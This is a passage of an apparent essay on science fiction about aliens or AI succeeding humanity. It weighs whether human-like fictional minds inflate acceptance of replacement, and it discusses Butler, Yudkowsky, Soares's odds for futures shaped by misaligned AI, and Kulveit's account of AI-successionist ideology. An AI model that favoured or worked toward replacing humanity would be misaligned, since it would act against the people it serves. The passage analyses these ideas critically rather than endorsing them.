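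The test has weaknesses. Perhaps anything that argues so convincingly about a slow movement has to feel something, in which case the second planet is impossible. The planet is also very hard to imagine. Someone who tries will probably picture cold, listless players, but listlessness is a feeling, so they have pictured an unhappy planet rather than one without feelings.

Watts gives a reason to doubt that the two planets would stay alike. He thinks art may be an exception to his argument, because enjoying it seems to need some self-awareness. Cunningham's explanation gives another: an automaton imitates conscious beings when blending in with them brings some advantage. Once the conscious beings had gone, it would have nobody to blend in with, and the quartet might soon stop rehearsing. That would fit the loss of music from Keeton's radio. So the two planets are a poor forecast, but comparing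 them can still show what a reader cares about.

Most authors simply stipulate whether their aliens have inner lives, as Stapledon did with the telepathy in *Star Maker*. Watts stipulates that his aliens feel nothing, but he also has his characters argue for it, on oddly weak evidence. In one test James asks a captive which objects are in front of it, and it leaves out a scrambler. Keeton decides that it thought she was asking which things it was aware of, and he concludes that Sarasti is right that scramblers aren't conscious. But to answer that question it would need to keep track of what it was aware of, and scramblers supposedly don't monitor their own thinking. James still isn't convinced.

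Readers believe that Keeton has feelings, mainly because he is telling the story. He warns them against relying on this when he says he might be the last sentient being in the universe, "if I'm even that much".

### Alexander's list and Soares's odds

*Blindsight* is also cited in arguments about which futures would be good. *Should The Future Be Human?* (Scott Alexander, 2024) asks when it would be acceptable for artificial intelligence to succeed humanity. Alexander lists consciousness first, and says that permanently erasing it from the universe might be a total loss. With luck, he says, anything clever enough to outcompete us will also be conscious, but consciousness may belong to only a few of the useful ways of processing information, a possibility for which he refers readers to *Blindsight*. The novel illustrates this possibility well, but it isn't evidence for it.

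He would also be more willing to accept successors who were distinct individuals rather than one hive mind, and who cared about art, science and philosophy. He thinks any successor would have a use for physics, but music may be an accident of how human brains developed, and a mind built for a single purpose might not have it. He doubts that people could merge with their successors, because they have never merged with their tools, even though surgeons could implant swords in people's arms.

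Alexander introduces the list with two stories. In the pleasant one, machines with recognisable hopes settle the galaxy, argue about politics and remember humanity fondly. In the grim one, a machine whose only goal is paperclips turns everything into them. The second story removes consciousness, individuals, art and all record of human history at once, so a reader who recoils from it can't tell which loss caused the reaction. The two planets differ in only one way. Scramblers fall in between, because they have science and technology but apparently no art.

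Alexander would have a doubt even about a successor that met every condition. He imagines a fleet crewed by conscious individual aliens, more advanced than we are, coming to kill everyone and take the Earth, and he would still want people to defeat it. He explains this by rights to life, liberty and property, and says he would be most willing to accept a successor that didn't replace us by force. The aliens' consciousness is relevant to whether their future would be good, but it doesn't entitle them to take the Earth from us.

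In 2022 Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who ranks a typical alien future well below a human one, guessed that the chance of many advanced alien species being sentient was between a quarter and a third. He also put the chance of a huge mistake in his thinking on the subject at about one in four. He didn't set out the theory of consciousness behind these figures, so they are best read as a report of his own uncertainty.

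To make the idea less strange, Soares describes a time machine that performs random actions and restarts history until a chosen result occurs. It would steer events more effectively than any general, without thinking. The example shows that achieving goals doesn't logically require awareness, but nobody can build the machine, and evolved creatures, which can't restart history, might need something like awareness to get by. Soares also warns that people see minds everywhere, even in stick figures in comic strips. The warning is fair for science fiction, where a few lines of good dialogue are usually enough to make readers see a mind.

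Unlike Alexander, he isn't sure that a lack of consciousness would ruin an alien future. Crystal creatures with no feelings might still have a wonderful history and make fascinating company, and he can imagine people deciding that the universe is better with them in it. But that universe still has humans to enjoy the company. Soares goes further and thinks that people might, on reflection, prefer a universe of evolved but unconscious creatures to an empty one. Perhaps they would, since a world in which intricate things happen may have some value. But preferring the flies of Regis III to bare rock is no reason to give up the crew of the *Invincible* for them.

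## Kind aliens who would change humanity: Butler and Yudkowsky

Unlike Watts's scramblers, the Oankali in Octavia Butler's Xenogenesis trilogy have an inner life. They feel grief and pleasure, love their mates and children, and can usually explain why they do things. They save the last survivors of a nuclear war. Many readers like them and still don't want them to inherit the Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, divided his readers in a similar way with *Three Worlds Collide*, a novella he published online in 2009. In it, very kind aliens propose to abolish human pain. The argument over both stories suggests that liking a successor isn't enough to make readers accept it.

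### The trade

*Dawn* (1987), the first of Butler's three novels, opens with Lilith Iyapo alone in a sealed room. Someone she can't see asks her questions and ignores hers. She turns out to be on a spaceship, 250 years after the war, and the Oankali have kept her and the other survivors in suspended animation while they restored the Earth. They are shaped roughly like humans, but writhing sensory tentacles cover their bodies, and Lilith panics when she first sees one. Butler deals with the disgust early. By the time Lilith learns what the Oankali want in return for rescuing her, she can walk beside one and argue with him.

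Endersby explains the biology behind the gene trade. The Oankali have three sexes, and the third, the ooloi, can sense genes directly and rearrange them. An ooloi designs a child by mixing the genes of a male and a female with others it has stored. The species lives by interbreeding with others, becoming something new each time. It got its tentacles from an earlier partner, and its members can no more give up trading than people can give up breathing. Since the human survivors can now have children only through an ooloi, Lilith regards the trade as genocide when she first understands it.

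The Oankali justify the trade with what they call the Human Contradiction. They say humans are highly intelligent and also hierarchical, and that the hierarchical tendency is much older. When intelligence serves the urge to dominate, people build weapons that can kill everyone. The first Oankali Lilith meets compares this to a cancer that the patient ignores. The comparison is effective because the Oankali found a cancer in Lilith and cured it without asking her, and she can hardly wish they hadn't.

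Butler largely agreed with the diagnosis. Endersby quotes an interview in which she called hierarchical behaviour "definitely inborn" and its combination with intelligence lethal. She hoped that people could restrain it by changing their cultures. The Oankali, who have read human genes, are certain that this is hopeless. Readers who have just learned of a nuclear war can hardly resent that judgment, but genes and one catastrophe are not enough to justify certainty. The Oankali also have a stake in the matter, since they find humans irresistible, and one ooloi says that in a very real way humans have captured them. Even a correct diagnosis wouldn't require this treatment, because beings who can rewrite a genome could presumably weaken the urge to dominate and then leave people free to have human children.

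### The resisters and Mars

Many of the survivors refuse to trade. In *Adulthood Rites* (1988) these resisters live in their own villages, healthy and long-lived but childless, and some steal mixed children who look human enough to pass. One gang takes Lilith's baby son, Akin, and sells him to a village called Phoenix. The Oankali could fetch him quickly, but they leave him there to learn about the resisters. He learns more than they intended and grows up convinced that the Oankali have wronged these humans.

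Akin bases his case on an Oankali custom. At every trade, part of the species stays unmixed in case the mixture fails, and he argues that humanity should have an unmixed branch too. The Oankali eventually agree to make Mars habitable and to restore the fertility of anyone willing to move there. They agree reluctantly, because they believe they are helping people breed children who will one day kill each other. Akin also believes in the Contradiction, but he thinks chance or the demands of a hard new planet might let humans escape it.

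The Mars colony improves the Oankali's moral position a good deal. A woman who takes an ooloi for a mate now has another way to have children, so her agreement means more than Lilith's did. The mixed children also no longer have to make up for the end of human children, who will still be born on Mars. A reader can then welcome the new species without giving up the old one. But the Oankali make the offer late, and they keep the Earth. Their living towns will eventually grow into ships and depart, leaving the planet stripped to bare rock.

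### How Butler divides the reader

SciFi Mind's *Octavia E. Butler's Xenogenesis Trilogy* traces the trilogy's shift in focus from Lilith to a child of the union and then to a maturing member of the new species. That last character, Jodahs, narrates *Imago* (1989) and is an ooloi, the sex that frightened Lilith most. Jodahs needs human mates to stay well, and its scent and touch make people want to stay with it. By now most readers hope it will succeed, although they dreaded much the same thing in the first novel. They know Jodahs better, but they have learned nothing that would make the original bargain fairer.

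Butler's mixed children keep separate selves and talk to their parents, and many of them plainly enjoy their lives. Clarke withheld this kind of evidence about the children the Overmind absorbed. So readers have decent grounds for thinking that the future Butler describes would be good, at least within the story.

Butler also makes it hard to side with the resisters. They have the better claim, but some of them rape, murder and raid each other's villages, and in *Dawn* one of the awakened humans kills Lilith's lover, Joseph, with an axe. Lilith stays between the two sides. Endersby writes that she never loses her anger or her fear of having betrayed humanity, yet she loves the children and keeps mating with the Oankali, partly because it is more intimate than any human sex.

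Critics disagree about how freely Butler's humans consent to sex with the Oankali. Reactor's *Sleeping With the Enemy* (2009) lists "consensual sex between humans and aliens" among the attractions of her fiction, though it also describes the survivors as "rescued/captured". Ploughshares' *Rape and the Ravages of Colonialism in Octavia E. Butler's Dawn* examines what consent can mean within an oppressive culture, and interprets the trilogy as an extended allegory of colonialism. The scenes with Joseph support the Ploughshares interpretation. When he refuses the ooloi Nikanj, it decides that his body has made a different choice and goes ahead. Lilith's later matings come closer to consent, but she still depends on the Oankali for everything.

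The colonial reading has a lot of support. *Dialogic Origins and Alien Identities in Butler's XENOGENESIS* (Peppers, 1995) puts both "rescued" and "choice" in quotation marks. Gerry Canavan wrote in his book on Butler that readers who want stories of brutal invaders from far away can find them in Earth's own history. Slave owners controlled whom their slaves could have children with, and Lilith is black, although the original cover showed her as white. Other critics have compared the Oankali to settlers, who come for the land and mean to stay.

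The comparison fits what the Oankali do to the Earth and to human fertility, but settlers rarely offered to become half like the people they displaced. McCombs and Webster, two contributors to the site Fiction Unbound, write that rescue means the end of the old, pure humanity, but the Oankali who trade give up their old form too. They are more generous than most conquerors, but the trade is still involuntary because only the Oankali chose to change.

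More favourable readings usually start from what people did before the Oankali came. Sáez de Adana (2012), in *The Ambivalence of the Gene Trade in Octavia E. Butler's Xenogenesis Trilogy*, emphasises the harm that humans have done to the Earth, which makes the Oankali look like healers. They did restore the forests, though they will eventually use up the planet. The Hooded Utilitarian's *Octavia Butler* finds the colonisers "both repulsive and sympathetic", which is probably how most readers feel. The same site's *Is Survival Always the Best Option?* is much more hostile, calling the Oankali parasitical and the trilogy a tale of survival at any cost.

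*All of Space and Still in a Box* objects instead to Butler's treatment of gender. It argues that the Oankali keep male and female behaviour strictly apart, and that Butler leaves their standards unchallenged while criticising similar ideas in humans. If so, the Oankali reflect familiar human assumptions about men and women, even though they have three sexes.

### The Babyeaters

Yudkowsky wrote his story to illustrate some points about naturalistic metaethics, which tries to explain what morality is without appealing to anything outside the natural world. Nate Soares, who estimated the odds of alien sentience, recommends it. In the story, a human ship investigating an exploding star meets two alien species on the same day. The first are crystalline, insect-like creatures who have science, poetry and centuries of peace, and eat nearly all their children.

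In *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the opening chapter, the ship's psychologist works out how the aliens came to eat their children. Their ancestors spawned hundreds of young at a time. They began to farm crystal when they were only about as clever as chimpanzees, and kept the whole tribe's young in shared pens. There was never enough crystal for all of them. Each parent gained by adding more children to the pen, but the tribe raised more healthy adults if it thinned them out. So the adults punished anyone who hid or spared a child, and they evolved emotions to match. Honour, friendship and loyalty later grew out of those emotions, and the psychologist reports that "The Babyeater word for good means, literally, to eat children."

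This explains why technology didn't end the practice. The Babyeaters could have altered themselves to bear one child each, but they love their children, and their morality is based on the sacrifice of overcoming that love. A reader on TV Tropes' *Headscratchers / Three Worlds Collide* objects that a species with such large broods would never become devoted to individual young, so eating them would be no sacrifice. The psychologist's account partly answers this. Once the tribe had thinned out the children in the pens, the survivors got more food and attention, and the species gradually began to have fewer children and give them more care.

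Peter Watts, reviewing the story in *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, called the Babyeaters' civilisation "peaceful, scientific, and undeniably moral". It is coherent, but the children don't share its morality. They can talk, they run away, and they scream as the adults swallow them. Digestion takes about a month, and the children are probably conscious for much of it. The crew's best argument for intervening is that the victims haven't yet acquired the values supposed to justify their deaths.

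The Babyeaters send the humans a long, careful argument that eating babies speeds up evolution and so helps a species survive. The pilot asks whether they have ever tried producing thousands of babies instead of hundreds, to speed it up further. They never have, though they easily could, which suggests that evolution isn't their real reason. People often defend suffering in the same way, by pointing to the character it builds or the art it inspires, but few propose adding more. They might answer that they value the present mixture of pleasure and pain for its own sake, but a Babyeater could say the same about the present number of babies.

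Yudkowsky also gives the Babyeaters their own science fiction. Nearly all the aliens in it are crystalline and eat their young, the Babyeater equivalent of humans in funny suits, because its writers didn't want them to be too strange for readers to feel for.

### The Super Happy People

The second species arrives in a ship that looks like a diseased blob and greets everyone with an offer of sex. Their biology explains the offer. A single chemical system carries both their genes and their thoughts, so they exchange thoughts when they mate and feel one another's emotions directly. When they learn that humans can't do this, their spokesman weeps that there is no trace of love among the stars. When they learn about the Babyeater children, most of their crew collapse in distress, and the Lady 3rd Kiritsugu, one of the few still able to function, takes command.

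She proposes that all three species change. The Babyeaters would stop eating children who can suffer. Humans would lose bodily pain, embarrassment and the miseries of romance. The Super Happies would take up some human interests, such as art and humour. Because humans and Super Happies want the Babyeaters to change, both species would compensate the Babyeaters by bearing extra infants and eating those infants just before they become conscious. The Babyeaters reject the plan, and the Super Happies decide to carry it out anyway.

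The Super Happies justify changing humans with the crew's own argument about the Babyeaters. They say that human children also feel pain before they are old enough to accept any philosophy that excuses it. The crew can reply that a grazed knee is a much smaller evil than being digested alive, and that most human children grow up glad to have lived. This is a good reply, but it turns the dispute into one about how much pain is too much, and the Super Happies feel other creatures' pain far more sharply than people do.

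The plan is partly fair, since the Super Happies would change themselves too. But they set the terms and have the power to enforce them. Several online readers thought the plan was an order presented as a compromise. Others wondered whether anything that anyone originally valued would survive if the Super Happies kept meeting new species and adjusting to each.

### Two endings

Yudkowsky wrote two endings and announced that he would call the second the true ending only if a reader thought of its solution in time. A reader did, so the second became the true ending.

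In the first ending, humanity accepts the change. A quarter of the ship's crew kill themselves when they learn the terms, as do many more people on Earth. The rest wait in crowded streets for the Super Happies' ships. Everyone who survives will be free of pain and will come to want things that now horrify them.

In the second, the Ship's Confessor, an officer who guards the crew's sanity and has sworn never to command, stuns the captain, Akon. He admits that Akon is sane, but he stuns him because Akon is honest and would keep his promise to the aliens. The Confessor takes the ship back to Huygens, a colony system on the only known route to Earth, and the crew makes its star explode to close the route. The explosion will kill fifteen billion people, and the crew gives the colony three hours and forty-one minutes' warning, which isn't enough to evacuate even a tenth of its children. When the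 president demands more time and threatens to destroy the ship, her own Confessor stuns her. In the last seconds, the pilot shouts a message to the human species: "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!"

Anyone who rejects the first ending because nobody agreed to it has at least as strong a reason to reject the second. The people of Huygens don't agree to die, and the one person who speaks for them is rendered unconscious for doing so. Preserving human values also requires the crew to break a promise and mislead a government. Someone could still defend the second ending by pointing to the number of people it protects from change, but they would have to give up consent as an absolute rule.

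The comments on the story come mostly from followers of one blog, so they are not a survey, but they show that people can object to the same offer for many different reasons. One commenter minded the result less than the fact that the change was sudden and came from outside. Another thought that keeping one's identity matters far more than any gain in happiness. A third replied in effect that people change greatly between the ages of five and twenty-five, and that much of the wish to stay the same is a bias towards whatever already exists. Yudkowsky remarked that the Super Happies were about as nice as aliens could be while remaining opposed to human values, and that some of his readers had come to agree with them.

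### What readers refuse

The main objection to the Oankali in Butler's trilogy is that they act without human consent. They leave living people's minds mostly as they were and change their descendants. If they had offered the trade without interfering with human fertility, and more and more people had chosen mixed families over many centuries, far fewer readers would call it genocide, even if the last unmixed human eventually died.

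The Super Happies would change living people's desires, so loss of identity is a bigger worry. Someone who now finds eating infants revolting would wake up wanting to do it. Her contentment afterward would be no comfort, because a Babyeater is content too. Consent wouldn't fully solve this problem, since she would have to agree to desires she now rejects.

It is less clear which values the Super Happies' plan would destroy. Yudkowsky has argued elsewhere that leaving out a single human value can ruin a future. For example, aliens who shared everything else with us but never got bored might repeat one perfect experience forever. But as a reader points out on All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, the Super Happies have friends, make new things and cross space out of curiosity, which undermines the story's warning against a life of mere pleasure. Humans would lose a narrower set of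 values, including the courage that pain calls for and perhaps some kinds of tenderness. People can reasonably disagree about whether those are worth the pain.

The humans in the story have already changed a great deal. Their law no longer forbids non-consensual sex, and the Confessor, who is old enough to remember when it did, cites his own generation's caution as a reason the old shouldn't be in charge. Many readers found this detail more disturbing than the aliens' plans. If they are right to be disturbed, staying human doesn't guarantee that people will keep the values those readers want to protect.

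Both stories show that a reader can understand a successor, believe in its kindness and still refuse it. That doesn't disprove the inflation claim, because sympathy may make readers more accepting of a successor without being enough to win them over. Some of Yudkowsky's commenters preferred the Babyeaters to the Super Happies because the Babyeaters had honour and a sense of sacrifice, or because they were too weak to impose their values on anyone. Another commenter reminded them that, at any moment, nearly half of the Babyeater species was dying in severe pain. The Babyeaters' familiar virtues may have led those readers to overlook this suffering.

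People can also object to such changes more or less strongly. One commenter said he would turn down the Super Happies' changes if they were offered as a gift, but couldn't justify killing fifteen billion people to avoid them.

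## Do human-like aliens make replacement look better than it is?

Most of what readers like in the Oankali and the Super Happy People is what these aliens share with people. The inflation claim generalises from reactions like theirs. It rests on four premises:

1. Most successors in fiction have minds much like ours, with feelings and aims that readers recognise.
2. People accept a successor more readily if it has such a mind.
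3. Most alien minds, if there are any, would be a good deal less like ours.
4. When people think about non-human futures in general, they picture the minds they know from fiction and don't correct for the difference.

If all four are true, so is the inflation claim, but people might still be right to accept a non-human future. They could recoil from a realistic alien for no better reason than they recoil from spiders. To show that fiction makes replacement look better than it is, one must therefore also show that a future without the human traits would be worse.

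### Putting oneself in an alien's place

In *Humans in Funny Suits*, published a year before his *Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky (2008) tried to explain why writers so rarely invent a mind that isn't human. People have always needed to predict one another, but a brain is too complicated to work out part by part, so they use their own brain as a model of other people's similar ones. He calls this empathic inference. It works among humans because they have much the same emotions and show them with the same facial expressions in every known culture. Our ancestors could tame or trap animals without modelling them in such detail, so they had little practice with any other kind of mind.

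Someone who tries this on an alien ends up predicting what a human would do. Yudkowsky imagines an alien watching the Marx Brothers with no idea what is going on, because it has never had anything like a sense of humour. A reader may pity it for missing the joke, but Yudkowsky adds that humans have never "antled", his made-up word for some alien pleasure, and don't feel the lack.

The mistake is hard to notice while making it. Old illustrations showed alien monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. Yudkowsky suspects that the artists found the women attractive and assumed a monster would too, without thinking about the biology of alien desire. He also found the Americans in the film *Psycho* (1960) stranger than most of the aliens he had seen on television, which suggests that the usual range of fictional alien minds is narrow.

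The essay argues from evolution with well-chosen examples and reports no study of readers. It makes a good case that fictional minds are too human, and a weaker case that readers won't notice. Yudkowsky doesn't discuss whether human-like aliens make anyone readier to be replaced, and his examples of monsters suggest the opposite, because a human appetite made them more frightening. The habit can also be at least partly unlearned. He says that biologists since the 1960s have largely stopped treating evolution as if it had feelings, but only after crushing evidence and clear mathematics persuaded them.

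Soares (2022), in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, applies the same idea to the question of who should hold the future. He argues that people can infer each other's feelings fairly reliably because they have similar brains, genes and ancestry, but that we share none of these with aliens. He regards almost all science fiction aliens as humans in funny suits, and recommends the stories *Three Worlds Collide* and "Kindness to Kin" for minds that are really different from ours.

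The advice is sensible, but *Three Worlds Collide* only partly avoids the problem, since some readers took sides because of the aliens' familiar virtues. An author who removed every familiar trait would struggle to get readers to finish the story.

Soares also gave odds for how good various futures would be. In one, a randomly chosen alien species that has built AI safely arrives tomorrow and reshapes the reachable universe to suit its goals. In another, people build a superintelligent AI that he calls misaligned, meaning it doesn't want what they would ideally want.

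| Outcome | What it means | Random aliens | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the value the future could have | 1 | ~0 |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as a universe of splendid human civilisations | 1 | ~0 |
| Pretty good | Less again, but at least as good as a universe of fairly happy lives by the standards of 2022 | 40 | ~0 |
| Conscious meh | Worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of experience in it | 20 | 1 |
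| Unconscious meh | The same, with little or no experience | 25 | 9 |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 5 | ~0 |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | ~0 | ~0 |

The figures are odds, so only their proportions within a column matter, and "~0" means a chance below half a percent. The alien column adds up to 92, so the chance of a pretty good future or better is about 46%, and the chance of one worse than nothing is about 5%. Soares gives misaligned AI a 90% chance of leading to a future with hardly any beings that can feel anything. He calls his guesses "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff".

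Soares warns against imagining aliens as human-like, yet he gives a random alien species nearly an even chance of producing a future at least as good as a universe of fairly happy people. Readers who trust fictional aliens too much may therefore be less wrong about real ones than his warning suggests. Soares would still count handing the universe to aliens as a great loss, because he thinks humans with well-designed AI could do far better.

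### Selection, projection and endorsement

Human-like writing could raise acceptance of replacement in several ways, which need different remedies. One is selection: stories show readers an unusually human-like sample of minds. In *Chickens in Space*, the critic Elana Gomel complains of aliens who are "just like us, only better", and gives the elephant-like invaders of Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's *Footfall* (1985) as an example. Whole chapters are set inside the invaders' heads as they agonise about broken relationships and bad bosses. Yet Yudkowsky's essay mentions Niven and Pournelle's earlier novel *The Mote in God's Eye* as a standard example of aliens done well, so the fault isn't simply a lack of talent.

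Film and television narrow the sample further, to aliens that audiences will tolerate. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that convincing alien bodies are expensive and that heavy prosthetics make it hard for an actor to show feeling. One recalled that the makers of *Babylon 5* had planned to have an actress play a male alien, but dropped the plan after viewers disliked the character.

Some invented numbers show how much selection could matter. Suppose that 10% of possible minds share what we value, but 90% of fictional minds do. Suppose also that readers accept 80% of the minds that share it and 10% of those that don't. Then:

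- Acceptance in fiction is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%.
- Acceptance over all possible minds is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17%.

These readers apply the same reasonable standard to every successor. They go wrong only if they finish the novels and conclude that about three-quarters of successors would be acceptable. Someone who worries about selection can trust their reaction to a particular book, as long as they remember that the book is a poor sample of possible successors.

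The size of the gap depends heavily on the 10%, and nobody knows the true figure. If it were Soares's 46%, readers would accept 42% of all possible minds, and the 73% in fiction would look much less misleading. The comparison is loose, since aliens might produce a good future without sharing our values, but it shows that the inflation claim needs some estimate of how strange real minds are.

Projection is a different error, in which readers fill thin descriptions with their own feelings. Soares imagines a race of ant-people who would gladly murder humans and lay eggs in the corpses, and are stopped only by a treaty backed by weapons. Humans respond by drawing cartoons in which cute ants discover the meaning of friendship. The ants complain that people imagine them having feelings that evolution never gave them. Soares himself finds the ants rather charming, and thinks people should be friendly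 even to aliens who aren't friendly back. The cartoons would become dangerous only if they persuaded somebody that the treaty no longer needed enforcing.

If readers in the invented example mistake half of the minds that don't share our values for minds that do, they will accept 45% of the minds that don't, instead of 10%. Acceptance in fiction rises only from 73% to about 77%, because fiction contains few strange minds to misread. Across all possible minds, it rises from 17% to nearly half. So reading about stranger aliens, as Soares recommends, would correct the sample but could make projection worse, unless the author described the strange minds fully enough to leave readers little to make up. Readers can easily project onto Lem's ocean because they know almost nothing about it.

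The third route is endorsement, in which the narrator, or a character the reader trusts, approves of what happens. Christianity Today's *Olaf Stapledon, Neglected Titan* (1976) quotes the final speech of *Last and First Men*, in which the speaker grants that man is of no account to the stars and calls him "a fair spirit, whom a star conceived and a star kills". The star is a parent as well as a killer, so extinction sounds almost like something that happens within a family, and a reader may well feel reconciled to it. But only the spores will outlast the Last Men, so there is no alien here whose mind could be too human, and the feeling comes from the way the speaker talks about humanity.

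A story's endorsement of replacement therefore has little to do with how human-like its aliens are, and a critic should account for the effect of that endorsement before blaming human-like aliens for readers' acceptance. A flat retelling, like the one of Targ's death, can help. If readers then stop accepting the replacement, the successor's mind didn't produce their acceptance.

A single book can use all three. In *Star Maker*, Stapledon gave his variously shaped aliens a common struggle towards "a more awakened state", a goal that many English people in 1937 would have shared. By treating mental progress as spiritual progress, he also told readers to approve of it. He could hardly describe what full awakening feels like, so readers had to imagine it themselves.

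### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases by features that might affect acceptance. It leaves out *Solaris* and *The Invincible*, in which nothing replaces humanity.

| Successor | Narrator | Continuity with humanity | Stated experience | Recognisable aims | Consent | Loss shown | Response invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosny's ferromagnetics | Outside voice, close to Targ | Iron from human blood | Unknown | None | Targ gives himself up | Yes, his whole family | Acceptance |
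| Wells's Martians | Human survivor | None | Yes | Conquest | No | Yes | Resistance |
| Stapledon's later species | One of the Last Men | Descent | Yes | Knowledge, affection, reverence | Seldom arises | Mostly from a great height | Acceptance, with late doubts |
| Stapledon's cosmic mind | A man who joins it | None after his return | Yes | Knowledge, love, worship | The travellers join freely | One paragraph | Awe |
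| Clarke's Overmind | Outside voice, ending with Karellen | The children | Unknown | Growth, according to Karellen | No | Yes, through parents and Jan | Awe and grief |
| Watts's scramblers | Siri Keeton | None | No | Survival | No | The crew's deaths | Dread |
| Butler's Oankali | Follows Lilith, then her children | Mixed children | Yes | Love, curiosity, trade | Under pressure | Yes | Divided |
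| Yudkowsky's Super Happies | Follows the human crew | Altered humans | Yes | Pleasure, kindness | Under threat | Yes, in both endings | Divided |

The columns for experience and aims match the last column rather badly, most plainly for the ferromagnetics and Wells's Martians, so a recognisable mind is not enough to produce acceptance. Agency seems to matter at least as much. In stories with calm endings, a dying planet or a failing star has usually doomed humanity already, and nobody has to overrule people who refuse, whereas the Oankali and the Super Happies do so constantly.

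But these eight famous cases differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate one cause. The last column also records how each text leans, and readers don't always agree with the text, as Jo Walton and her husband show. The comparison does count against the simplest version of the inflation claim, that a human-like mind is both necessary and sufficient for acceptance. A smaller influence could easily exist without showing up in a table like this.

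The Overmind is the hardest case for the claim, because it is thoroughly strange and yet many readers accept it. A defender could reply that the Overlords are human-like, and that their envy persuades readers that joining the Overmind must be worthwhile. That is probably true, but every novel has a human-like character, and if any such character can count as the source of readers' acceptance, then no reader's acceptance could ever be evidence against the claim. It is better to treat the Overlords' envy as an endorsement, and to admit that readers accept the Overmind even though its own mind is not human-like.

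Leaving an alien mind vague may also inflate readers' acceptance of replacement, just as making it human-like does. Clarke barely describes the Overmind, so readers find little in it to dislike. Watts describes his scramblers in great detail, and hardly anyone wants them to inherit the galaxy. A realistic alien would be more like the scramblers in this respect, since people would find more oddities the longer they studied it.

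The Oankali are the opposite case. Suppose they made the same trade, with the same results for the children, but felt nothing for humans and couldn't explain themselves. Readers who now hesitate would probably refuse at once. If so, the Oankali's warmth did raise acceptance, from almost none to a divided response, as the inflation claim predicts.

However, the aliens' likeness to humans seems to have made only some of readers' judgements more favourable. The Oankali are warm parents, which gives readers a reason to think the mixed children will have good lives, but doesn't make it permissible to take away people's fertility. Their human-like minds may even make that look worse. They understand what a refusal is, so readers can blame them for ignoring one, whereas nobody blames the ferromagnetics for anything.

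### Villains, paperclips and relief

Gomel also complains about aliens who are "just like us, only worse". Human history is full of invasions, so writers assume that aliens would invade too, and forget that Alexander the Great and the East India Company had political and economic reasons for their conquests. Her example is the Bugs in Robert Heinlein's *Starship Troopers* (1959), who fight humanity because the plot requires it. If stories like these are common enough, giving aliens human motives could make people less willing to accept a successor.

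The invented numbers suggest how common villains would have to be to close the gap. Suppose that half of the 90% are villains with human vices, and that readers never accept them. Acceptance in fiction falls from 73% to 37%, still more than twice the 17% for all possible minds. The two figures would be equal only if friendly aliens made up a fifth of all fictional minds. Counting minds may mislead, though, since one very frightening film can affect people's intuitions more than many stories about kindly aliens.

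The villains might also be fairly realistic. One of Gomel's readers argues that any species that dominates its planet must be aggressive and territorial, and that a race of cows or sheep would never get into space. That argument is hasty, because humans also got into space by cooperating in very large numbers. If it is even partly right, though, real aliens would resemble the invaders in their aggression, and that aggression, rather than their strangeness, would make people who saw a realistic picture of them less willing to accept humanity's replacement.

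Some people think fiction's main effect has been to spread fear. In Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur, calls the danger of AI wiping out humanity "a made-up risk" that exists mainly because of science fiction and the movies. He offers this as a broad impression. His claim is also about how likely extinction is, not how good the world would be afterwards, and a person can think the risk tiny and still find the prospect appalling.

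Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher with some sympathy for AI that doesn't share human preferences, thinks people undervalue a future run by such AI because they picture it as too alien. The stock image is a machine that turns everything into paperclips. He suspects, partly because of a poll he ran on Twitter, that this image is a big reason many effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, expect such a future to be nearly worthless. He thinks a mind with a silly goal could still enjoy achieving it, just as people enjoy acquiring luxury wristwatches. He also expects AI systems that learn from human writing to absorb many human concepts, which would make their aims less random than turning everything into paperclips.

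A Twitter poll can show what people picture, but it can't show that the picture caused their opinion. Someone might have reached the opinion by argument and kept the paperclips as an illustration. Barnett's point about human writing is stronger, since it challenges the assumption that realistic non-human minds would be very unlike ours. But it applies only to AI, because aliens on a distant planet would not have learned from human writing.

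Barnett was responding in part to Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, who thinks people feel goodwill towards AI successors because they compare them to the children we raise. Christiano thinks it would be just as accurate to compare them to the corporations we create, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising its profits. Barnett says his own sympathy doesn't come from thinking of AI as a child. For people whose sympathy does, PepsiCo is a good test, because it is also a human creation but doesn't inspire the affection a child does.

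In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit explains the appeal of AI replacing humanity without referring to fiction. He thinks the idea spreads because it relieves cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Many people who build AI know the argument that it could take control from humans, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Other people grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, or have always believed that technical progress makes life better and don't want to end up on the wrong side of history. Believing that replacement is desirable or inevitable resolves these conflicts and lets the people building the successor see themselves as heroes. Kulveit expects the idea to appeal most to those closest to the work. He thinks the resulting ideologies are false and dangerous, but his explanation of why they spread doesn't depend on whether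 they are true.

Kulveit gives a plausible mechanism but doesn't measure how many people it has affected. It could also explain the opposite view, since people who campaign against AI successors can see themselves as heroes too. It fits engineers who build AI better than it fits readers of novels. Rosny's readers in 1910 had no part in creating the ferromagnetics, though they might have wanted relief from grief by the last page.

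Some of the material that Kulveit says these ideologies use does appeal to human likeness. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called future machines our "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form", and Richard Sutton, who compared AI to children who grow into beings of their own. So the two explanations can work together, since the wish for relief can give people a motive to accept a successor and its resemblance to a child can give them an excuse. But Kulveit's account predicts enthusiasm among people close to AI development, while the inflation claim predicts it among people who grew up on stories about friendly aliens. These groups may overlap so much in San Francisco that they are hard to tell apart.

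### What the advocates cite

If kindly fictional successors had made people more willing to accept humanity's replacement, we might expect supporters of replacement to mention them. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises symposia under the name Worthy Successor. A WIRED report of June 2025, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted in part, describes one of them. Faggella believes that the aim of advanced AI should be to create a mind so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life.

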